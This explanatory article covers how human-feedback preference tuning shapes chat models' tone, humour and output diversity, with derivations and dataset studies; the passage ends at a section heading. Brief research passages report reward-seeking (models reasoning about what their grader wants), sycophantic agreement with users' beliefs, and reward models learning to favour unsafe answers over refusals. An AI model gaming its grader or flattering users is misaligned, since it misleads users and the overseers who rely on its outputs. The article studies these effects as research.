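# How human feedback training shapes the tone and creativity of chat models

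## How a text predictor becomes a chat model with a style

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. In the first stage of its development, called pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model behave as an assistant. One well-known part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind people chose.

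Users often describe chat models as polite, eager, wordy and prone to using bullet points, and many complain that the models' stories and jokes all sound alike. People usually blame human feedback training (RLHF). That is plausible, since RLHF is meant to change how answers come across, but other parts of training also shape style.

### One prompt, stage by stage

A base model treats the prompt "tell me a joke about coffee" as the opening of an unknown document and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The next text may be a joke, but it may also be a request for a joke about tea, if the document looks like a list of requests, or a rude forum reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), gives a real example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then moved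 on to executive orders, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Pretraining determines which coffee jokes the model can reproduce, which kinds of language it can write, and how common each is relative to the rest.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers, written by people or by other models, and train the base model to predict those answers as it predicted web text. For the coffee prompt, the example might be a two-line pun. From many such examples, the model learns to answer requests. It also learns whatever else the examples have in common, such as their length, an opening "Sure!", or an emoji after the punchline. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the classic account of the whole procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they built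 InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For SFT they used about 13,000 prompts, and hired contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of them. The example answers to the contractors' own prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a sentence or two.

Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to the coffee prompt. One might be "Why did the coffee file a police report? It got mugged." Another might be a monologue by a decaf bean at a support group. A rater, or annotator, marks which is better, and these recorded choices are called preference data. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so a single prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. Collecting the data doesn't change the model yet, but it limits what later training can reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, points out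 that only sampled answers can enter the process, so raters can't choose a joke that no model produced. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, so a weak pun can be recorded as the preferred answer if the other options are weaker.

Developers then train a reward model on these pairs. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Training fits the scores so that, for two answers A and B,

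P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 1 point higher than B, A wins about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the odds, because they depend only on the gap. The pairs don't show whether raters liked the mugging pun because it was short or because it was familiar, so the reward model may learn to give higher scores for either trait.

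In the reinforcement learning stage, the model generates new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty, weighted by β, reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting distribution, and the balance between reward and penalty determines how far a slight preference for one joke can grow. While SFT teaches a model to copy examples token by token, RLHF scores whole answers and, as Lambert stresses, makes some less probable as well as others more probable. It can therefore turn a model that tells forty coffee jokes at varying rates into one that mostly tells a single joke, without teaching it any new ones.

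Many developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the recorded pairs. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. DPO is derived from the same objective as RLHF, reward minus KL penalty, so in theory it aims for the same result with fewer components. One practical difference relevant to style is that RLHF scores jokes the model has just produced, whereas basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often from other models. Song points out that this can mean training on answers the model would rarely give. The term "preference tuning" covers both methods.

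Developers also often use AI models instead of people to compare responses, because a human judgement costs about a dollar or more, by Lambert's estimate, and one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge model follows a written list of principles, and in newer "rubric" training it uses a checklist for each prompt. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, and AI judgements the reverse. Twenty people will disagree about the decaf monologue, whereas a single judge model may favour the same sort of joke every time and so bias the whole dataset. Song's survey covers several such biases, including a preference for longer answers and for answers from the judge's own model family.

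Sometimes the training signal comes from a rule instead of a judge. For example, a program can check the answer to a maths problem, though not whether a coffee joke is funny. Reinforcement learning on maths changes the same network that produces the jokes, so it could also affect style without reflecting anyone's taste.

### Four things that people call "creativity" or "tone"

Style is the way an answer expresses its content, through word choice, sentence structure, attitude, length and layout. Style and content are hard to separate, especially in jokes, where most of the humor depends on the wording. People discussing how feedback training affects style tend to conflate four properties that can change independently.

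Register is the kind of language suited to a situation, such as formal, technical, casual or intimate. Tone is the attitude the language conveys toward the reader, such as warm, brisk or apologetic. Researchers usually measure both by counting how often features such as contractions, second-person pronouns, hedges, long noun phrases and exclamation marks appear per thousand words. These counts are easy to make and repeat, but a high rate of exclamation marks can indicate either warmth or panic.

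Playfulness covers jokes, wordplay, unusual metaphors and other signs that an answer is not wholly serious. Counting words does not detect it reliably, so researchers use trait annotation, in which people or a model mark whether each text contains jokes, or rate how much joking it contains on a fixed scale. These labels record attempts at humor without measuring whether they succeed.

Creative quality means how good readers find a story, poem or joke as a piece of writing. It is commonly measured by showing readers two pieces, asking them to pick one, and ranking pieces or models by how often they win. Readers disagree a good deal about humour. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), an entry in a contest for joke-writing systems that came with about 2,500 human comparisons of jokes, cites an agreement score of about 0.49 among annotators of puns, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect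 agreement. It suggests treating each verdict as a sample from a range of tastes rather than as the right answer. A win rate for jokes therefore depends on which readers judged them.

Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, in wording or in meaning. To measure it, researchers sample the same prompt many times and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They then average the distance between all pairs of answers. *Persona Generators* (2026) uses embeddings to map generated jokes, and the jokes from ordinary prompting cluster around skeletons, atoms and a snail at a car dealership. When answers repeat often enough, researchers can simply count the repeats. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), 25 puns made up about 90% of the puns collected from ChatGPT, and four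 of them made up more than half.

The complaint that feedback training "made models less creative" can't be tested until someone specifies a measure, because playfulness, quality and diversity can vary separately. A model that gave the same excellent coffee pun a hundred times would score well on playfulness and judged quality but close to zero on diversity. Another could give a hundred different jokes that were all stiff. An elegy can be superb writing without being playful.

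### Who the annotators are and what they are told

Annotators include hired contractors, experts in a field, and ordinary users who choose between two replies in a chat window. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured their agreement with the researchers' rankings and their skill with sensitive material. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%.

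Ouyang and colleagues published the general guidelines they wrote for the final evaluations, which call for answers that are helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpful answers should use clear language and not be overly long or rambling. In borderline cases, raters should ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The priorities were different during training, when helpfulness to the user came ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. In the data for the reward model, 45.6% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers called for generated text, a category whose published examples include a short story about a bear at the beach, a Facebook advert and rap lyrics. The customer assistant test is an odd way to judge rap lyrics, though it is sensible for a question about a cancelled subscription.

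*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent and much larger public dataset. It contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, though the United States, Britain and Canada account for 85% of the annotators in the general-purpose part. Three to five people judge each pair of answers, on a scale from one being much better to the other being much better, and give a short reason. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity, which includes readable formatting. Length and complexity are mostly tie-breakers.

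Annotators also rate every answer on five axes: correctness, coherence, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness. None measures humour or originality. A list of checkboxes, mostly for faults, includes "Contains style changes", but in context this refers to unwarranted changes from earlier turns of the conversation. Raters can still credit a joke they enjoy under overall helpfulness, which covers any quality the other axes miss, but the guidelines don't call for it.

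Some creative writing is never judged, because annotators skip prompts that call for more than 2,000 words and prompts that ask for unsafe content, including profanity, even when the user is writing a novel. After the judging, Wang and colleagues keep the three verdicts that agree best. They discard the pair if even those three lie more than two points apart, because the task may be too subjective or an annotator may have missed something. This filter makes sense for coding questions, but it probably also discards jokes that divide annotators. Only the annotators' choices reach the reward model, and these may differ from what the guidelines request.

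### Other sources of a style, and the comparison that would separate them

Suppose a finished chat model gives the mugging pun nine times in ten and adds a coffee-cup emoji. Raters may have preferred such answers, or an AI judge may have scored them highly. The pun may also be the most common coffee joke on the web, in which case the base model was already likely to produce it, and the emoji may come from the SFT examples. Or the friendliness may come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places ahead of the user's message. The InstructGPT paper includes a sample prompt that introduces Marv, a chatbot that answers reluctantly and with sarcasm. A sentence like that can reverse a model's tone without further training.

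*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern in one open model's fiction, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Stories can create a habit like this even if no rater ever preferred Elias to another name. Raters' preferences can also influence the SFT stage. Many SFT examples today come from chat models that have themselves been through preference tuning, so a model trained on them can pick up tastes that raters expressed about another model. OpenAI's team also used the reward model's scores to choose which version of the InstructGPT SFT model to keep.

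To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers would make two copies of one SFT model, tune only one on preferences, and change nothing else. They would then draw many answers from each, using the same prompts, system prompt and sampling settings. Comparing a base model with a finished product doesn't isolate this effect, because the two differ by all of post-training. The InstructGPT experiments come closer, but their models also differed in other ways. The baseline SFT model went through the example answers 16 times, while the starting point for RLHF went through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The main InstructGPT models also got more pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could have contributed to a difference in style.

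Lambert prints a better-matched pair of answers to the question of what RLHF is, from the Allen Institute for AI's open model Tülu 3 70B before and after DPO. The SFT version answers in four plain paragraphs, while the DPO version's answer is longer and uses numbered points and bold headings. Measuring the difference, rather than illustrating it, would require hundreds of prompts. The Tülu 3 team also took its preferences mainly from an AI judge, so the comparison concerns preference tuning in general rather than human feedback specifically. Isolating the effect of human feedback would require tuning two copies of the SFT model on the same pairs of answers, one with human labels and one with a judge model's. Training a third copy only to imitate the winning answers would help separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of training on better examples.

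## Why a slight preference can become a strong habit

Raters comparing two decent coffee jokes may only slightly prefer one kind, yet the finished model can tell that kind most of the time. This is partly because of the quantity that preference tuning maximises. In the exact formula for its maximum, small differences in reward have exponentially large effects.

### From 52.4% of votes to 43% of answers

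Reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to convert the gap between two answers' scores into the odds that a judge will choose one over the other. Conversely, if judges choose A over B in a share p of comparisons, the gap between the answers' scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose judges choose an answer with a certain wording over an otherwise equal answer without it 52.4% of the time, a figure from one experiment on such preferences. The gap is then ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096.

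For a prompt x, RLHF adjusts the model's distribution over answers, π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the answers y the model generates. The reference π_ref is the model's distribution before tuning, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the model's own answers. This average is zero if tuning hasn't changed the distribution.

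At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That means r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) comes to the same number for every answer, since otherwise it would pay to shift probability toward the answers where it was higher. Rearranging gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned probability is proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward / β). For any two answers Z(x) cancels, so tuning multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap / β).

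With β = 0.05, a gap of 0.096 multiplies the odds by exp(0.096 / 0.05), or about 6.8. If the wording appeared in 10% of answers before tuning, its odds were 1 to 9. They become 6.8 to 9, and the wording now appears in about 43% of answers. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the wording, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 23% |
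| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 93% |

The share stops at 43% in the third row because of the penalty. Going from 10% to 43% adds about 0.032 to the average reward and about 0.018 to the penalty. Going to 100% would add 0.086 to the reward but 0.115 to the penalty, a net loss. If judges had split 60 to 40, the preference would have been strong enough to overcome the penalty, and the same β would have raised the wording's share from 10% to 99.7%.

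The calculation assumes that the wording adds the same 0.096 to any answer, and that answers with it are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, but one trained on noisy data could easily miss or exaggerate such a small effect. The result also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The formula describes the end point of a perfect optimisation, but developers stop real runs earlier, which would usually leave the wording between 10% and 43%.

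### A taste for the familiar

That example depends on judges liking one particular wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a preference that could affect every prompt. They argue that people have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text. They draw on well-known findings in psychology, such as the mere-exposure effect (people come to like things they have met often) and processing fluency (text that is easy to take in seems truer and better).

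As a measure of familiarity they use the log-probability that a base model gives to an answer. A model trained to predict an enormous amount of text gives high probability to text of a common kind. They then write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the formula for the tuned model produces an extra factor, exp((α / β) log π_ref(y | x)), which is the same as π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α / β. The noise cancels, because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The result is

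π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising a set of probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the relative gaps between them. Suppose that raters find four coffee jokes equally funny, and that the model produces them 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time before tuning. If α is twice β, then γ = 3. The cubes of the four probabilities are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which become 64, 27, 8 and 1% after rescaling. The chance that two requests get the same joke rises from 30% to 49%.

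The effect is strongest where many answers are about equally good. If a question has one correct answer, the usefulness term outweighs everything else, and concentrating on that answer does no harm. A request for a joke or story has many acceptable answers, so familiarity can decide which one the model gives.

The derivation simplifies by using π_ref for both the base model, whose probabilities measure familiarity, and the starting model, which the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to. Developers usually start preference tuning from an SFT model, whose favourite jokes may differ from the base model's. In that case, the tuned distribution is proportional to the base model's probability raised to the power α / β, times the SFT model's probability. Tuning still favours typical answers, but it no longer simply sharpens the SFT model's distribution.

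### The HelpSteer test

To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

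Raters tended to find the more typical of two answers more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the difference in typicality between two answers grew by one standard deviation, the odds that raters preferred the more typical one for helpfulness rose by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of comparing answers matched on correctness.

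This is good evidence that raters' helpfulness scores rise with typicality for reasons other than correctness, but weaker evidence that raters like familiarity for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation, completeness and grammar, and a base model may well give higher probability to clean, well-organised prose. Some of α could therefore be a reasonable preference for better writing. Separating that from a preference for familiarity would take an experiment that changes how familiar an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. This may not be possible for jokes, since readers may enjoy a pun partly because they recognise its form.

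The test also did not train a model on the HelpSteer preferences to see whether variety fell. Putting the estimated α into the formula for γ is no substitute, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.05, γ would be about 12, enough to eliminate almost everything except the favourite. But for two answers of 200 tokens each, a difference of 0.1 in the average is a difference of 20 in the total, so the corresponding α for whole answers is 200 times smaller. That would reduce γ to about 1.06, or to about 1.6 for answers of 20 tokens.

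Even those figures are only rough, because α and β are on different scales. The α from HelpSteer is in log-odds of HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings. A training run's β is in units of that run's reward, which comes from a different reward model and different judges, and which developers may have rescaled. A meaningful γ would need α and β from the same run. The test does support the sign of α, and so the direction of the effect.

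### Explanations that blame the objective

If α were zero, the sharpening that Zhang and colleagues describe would disappear, but other researchers think preference tuning would still narrow a model's answers. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) showed that RLHF with a KL penalty tends to amplify the kind of answer the majority likes, a problem known as preference collapse.

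The Bradley-Terry example already contains this problem. If a model starts out telling puns and absurd monologues equally often, and 52.4% of readers prefer puns, tuning at β = 0.05 makes it tell puns 87% of the time. A model that reflected its readers' tastes would tell them 52.4% of the time. The vote share could also be the same whether all the readers are nearly indifferent or they form two camps with firm opinions. The shift to puns matters little to indifferent readers, but if there are two camps, nearly half the readers now rarely get the joke they wanted.

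Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the blame on the KL penalty. The penalty combines two terms, as this identity shows:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y | x)].

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. The last term, which Slocum and colleagues call the cross-entropy term, favours answers that were already likely under the starting model. Ordinary RLHF gives both terms the same weight, β, but Slocum and colleagues propose setting the weights separately. If the entropy term has weight a and the cross-entropy term has weight b, the best distribution is proportional to π_ref^(b / a) exp(r / a), and developers can get more variety by raising a.

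With the formula written this way, the explanations from the data and from the objective overlap, because typicality bias adds α log π_ref to the reward, which is the same as adding α to the weight b. Developers who knew α could cancel the sharpening by raising the entropy weight from β to β + α. This would also weaken the pull toward real quality, because the formula would divide r_true by β + α instead of β.

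*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from January 2026, argues that collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning to do so. The paper seems right about what pushes the model towards collapse. Without a penalty, the model that maximises average reward gives its top-scoring answer every time, even if that answer leads by only 0.096. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. An outcome with twice the reward of another then appears twice as often, rather than every time.

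Two other papers seem to disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that it does, in the sense that every answer with some probability before tuning keeps some afterwards. The opposing paper is *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). Skobelev, Fithian and Han summarise its argument in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026): common choices of reward and penalty have a concentrated distribution as their optimum, whichever direction the KL divergence runs in. Both claims can be true. In the example with γ = 3, the rarest joke keeps a 1% probability, but a user who asks ten times has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it.

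If concentration is the optimum, collecting more preference data won't remove it. A larger dataset gives a more accurate estimate of raters' preferences, including any preference for the familiar, and the formula still amplifies that estimate. SFT differs because it trains the model to match the full range of the example answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that as a model's distribution approaches the one that produced the examples, its variety must approach that of the examples. They also fine-tuned four small chat models on people's responses to three social surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers to the same question from three of the models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough survey data, all four models came close to the human level. Survey responses are much simpler than stories, but the result is evidence against the idea that language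 models narrow whatever they learn.

γ depends on the ratio α / β, so it is hard to blame the data or the objective alone. When α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, γ is 3 and the favourite joke rises from 40% to 64%. With the same raters but a β of 0.5, γ is 1.2 and the favourite rises from 40% to 43%. Either reducing the bias in the data or strengthening the penalty would preserve variety, though a stronger penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

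### How a rewarded habit reaches other contexts

All these formulas treat each prompt separately. A reward for puns in answers about coffee changes the best distribution for coffee prompts but not for condolence letters. In a real network, however, the same parameters produce both, so an update that makes puns more likely in answers about coffee can also make them more likely in condolence letters. Low scores and the KL penalty can remove those puns only if the training prompts include requests for condolence letters, because developers compute both only on training prompts.

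Several groups have recently begun to study such changes as a kind of natural selection. In the simplest version, a share p of a model's answers has some trait, and those answers receive s more reward on average than the rest. Training then changes p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)s. A trait that never appears can't spread, even if raters would have liked it. A trait found in one answer in a thousand spreads slowly at first, because the model rarely produces it and so is rarely rewarded for it. A trait spreads fastest when half the answers have it.

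*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how one model's developers trained it, borrows this idea from population genetics. The developers could predict how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning more accurately by combining how common each behaviour was after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with its advantage under the reward. A related equation uses the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, because training can't favour one answer over another when they all score alike. The developers fitted one constant on a single run, and the equation's predicted gains in each part of the reward then had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The behaviours they studied were safety-related, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that jokes or warmth follow it.

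Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more formal version called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers hope these measurements can be used to test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread. They checked the framework on several training setups and models.

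Variety in the training prompts could favour general habits over specialised ones. Suppose training covers 20 kinds of prompt equally. A habit that helps with only one kind, such as ending limericks on a particular rhyme, is reinforced in a twentieth of the updates, while one that helps a little everywhere, such as a friendly opening, is reinforced in all of them. Even if the friendly opening helps only a tenth as much per answer, its log-odds grow twice as fast. Adding more kinds of prompt widens the gap, and the general habit can become the more common one even if it starts out rarer.

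These researchers are most concerned about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and supplies it. The reason, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), is that tracking the grader reliably earns a high reward under almost any reward function. *Physics of RL*, a blog post that analyses a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety makes up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. There is also some evidence from a real reinforcement learning run, which trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reasoning about the grader increased over the run. This is evidence about reinforcement learning in general, not about human preferences.

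This reasoning seems to extend naturally to tone, though that is an inference. If judges slightly prefer a cheerful opening or a tidy list on many kinds of prompt, training should favour it over styles suited to particular occasions. A joke that works only in small talk should spread less far. How far would depend on how similarly the network handles other conversations, if Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, is right that rewarded tendencies generalise between domains according to their similarity. Because this similarity is a property of the network, it needn't match a human reader's sense of which occasions are alike. Developers who reward puns in small talk would therefore have to check whether puns also appear in very different writing, such as condolence letters.

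## What preference datasets reward

Preference tuning can turn people's slight preferences into strong habits in a model, but the formulas don't show what those preferences are. Some evidence comes from public datasets of people's choices between answers, which researchers search for traits that the chosen answers tend to share.

An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, analysed about 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on a list of traits, and a regression estimated how much each trait raised an answer's chance of being chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. This method can detect only traits on the list.

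### Finding traits without a list

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive the list from the data. For each pair, they convert both answers to embeddings of 1,536 numbers and subtract one from the other. The result represents how answer A differs from answer B, but people can't interpret its individual numbers. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four per pair. Because each pair uses so few, each feature tends to capture a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as lists against paragraphs. A feature's value is positive when A has more of the trait and negative when B does.

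GPT-5 names each of these features by reading five pairs with high values on it and describing what separates the answers, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if its values don't correlate significantly with those labels. About 20 of the 32 features remain in a typical dataset.

The last step is a regression for each surviving feature:

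P(people choose A) = σ(a + b·z + c·d).

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Including d matters for playfulness because people often choose longer answers, and jokes are usually shorter than advice. Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in A's win rate between pairs in which A has more of the trait and pairs in which B does, at equal length. Since they shuffle the order of the answers, an effect of +10% means the answer with more of the trait wins about 55% of the time, not 60%.

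On average, predictions from these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as those of a reward model trained on the same choices. The figure was 93% for votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. These features therefore leave out most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF.

### Informality wins on Reddit and loses in PRISM

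Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the effects that bear on style:

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate | Share of pairs where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3% | 11% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone, nothing inflammatory | +9% | 10% |
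| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14% | 11% |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Narrative prose instead of lists | −48% | 16% |
| Tülu 3 | Serious tone without humour | −12% | 12% |

The Reddit data consists of comments written by people and uses upvotes to measure preference. In PRISM, demographically varied participants talked to chat models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Community Alignment also collected conversations about values. An AI judge supplied most of the preferences in the Tülu 3 data.

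An effect of +7% means that the more informal Reddit comment wins only 53.5% of the time. But in the idealised formula for preference tuning, with β at 0.05, that is enough to raise the share of answers with slang from 10% to about 65%.

The +3% for jokes is less certain. Fifteen of the 25 Reddit features have larger effects, but only 12 of the 25 are statistically significant, so the jokes feature probably isn't. Movva and colleagues have better evidence from a separate comparison, in which an AI judge labelled 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same 12 traits. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against that tone.

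Movva and colleagues conclude that Reddit users prefer informality and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM prefer responses without them. The contrast looks real, but what it shows about playfulness is less clear, because the full description of the joke trait is a flippant joke "instead of substantive advice". Someone who asked how to fix a leaking tap might reject such an answer because it doesn't explain the repair. An answer that explained the repair and included a joke would test the taste for humour more directly.

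The method also compares answers without looking at the prompt, so it can't distinguish a pun the user requested from a pun in reply to a question about grief. Adding the prompt barely improved the predictions for most datasets. In HH-RLHF, however, accounting for how the prompt and answer fit together raised AUC, a common measure of prediction quality, from 0.647 to 0.674 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). So fit seems to matter in the dataset whose annotators reject flippant jokes.

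Annotators can appear to dislike a topic when it only fits the prompt poorly. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability has an effect of −34%, although three quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the planet's sake. Misplaced jokes could produce a negative effect in the same way.

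Such an effect can still do damage, because a reward model is trained on people's choices without their reasons. Movva and colleagues demonstrated this with refusals, which have an effect of −31% on Arena. Voters there often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal, and a reward model trained on their votes scored 8.9% on safety questions where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly showed this pattern, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. If a reward model learns to penalize jokes as readily, it could give them low scores even where they are welcome.

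### Measuring strength

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, return to a fixed list, this time of 40 traits. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair and marks which answer is, say, friendlier. It can also mark both or neither. Findeis and colleagues then compare its labels with people's choices, using three numbers:

- Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picks one answer as having more of the trait.
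- Cohen's kappa measures how far people's choices agree with those picks, beyond chance. Since chance agreement here is one half, kappa is twice the rate of agreement, minus 1.
- Strength is kappa times relevance.

On Chatbot Arena, the two answers differ in creativity in 22% of pairs, and voters choose the more creative one in about 65% of those. Kappa is therefore 0.30, and strength is 0.30 × 0.22, or about 0.07. In 100 pairs, the more creative answer wins about 14 times and loses about 8, and the other 78 pairs don't differ in creativity. A strength near zero can mean that people are indifferent to a trait or that pairs rarely differ in it.

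Findeis and colleagues analysed 10,000 English conversations from Arena, about 8,000 from PRISM, and 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which several kinds of judge rated the same answers.

| Trait of the answer | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
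| More confident | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| More casual language | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Friendlier | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| More creative and original | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| More humour | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Raters in all three datasets prefer longer and more structured answers. Friendlier answers also do well in MultiPref and PRISM, but Arena voters are close to indifferent to friendliness. The answers differ in friendliness in 36% of Arena pairs, and the friendlier one wins only 53% of those. Enthusiasm matters most in MultiPref. Creativity has a positive strength in all three datasets, while humour's is close to zero, mainly because so few pairs differ in it.

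In MultiPref, the more formal answer tends to win when the model notices a difference in formality, but the more casual answer tends to win in the much smaller set of pairs where it notices a difference in casualness. The right level of formality may depend on the request, which an average over thousands of pairs can't show.

Unlike Movva and colleagues, Findeis and colleagues don't hold length constant. Friendly answers often add a greeting or an offer of help, so some of friendliness's strength could come from length. Findeis and colleagues also found that the AI labels for verbosity, structure, confidence and factual correctness tend to be correlated. The 0.10 for confidence on Arena may therefore partly reflect a preference for longer or more accurate answers.

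### How far length and formatting move a leaderboard

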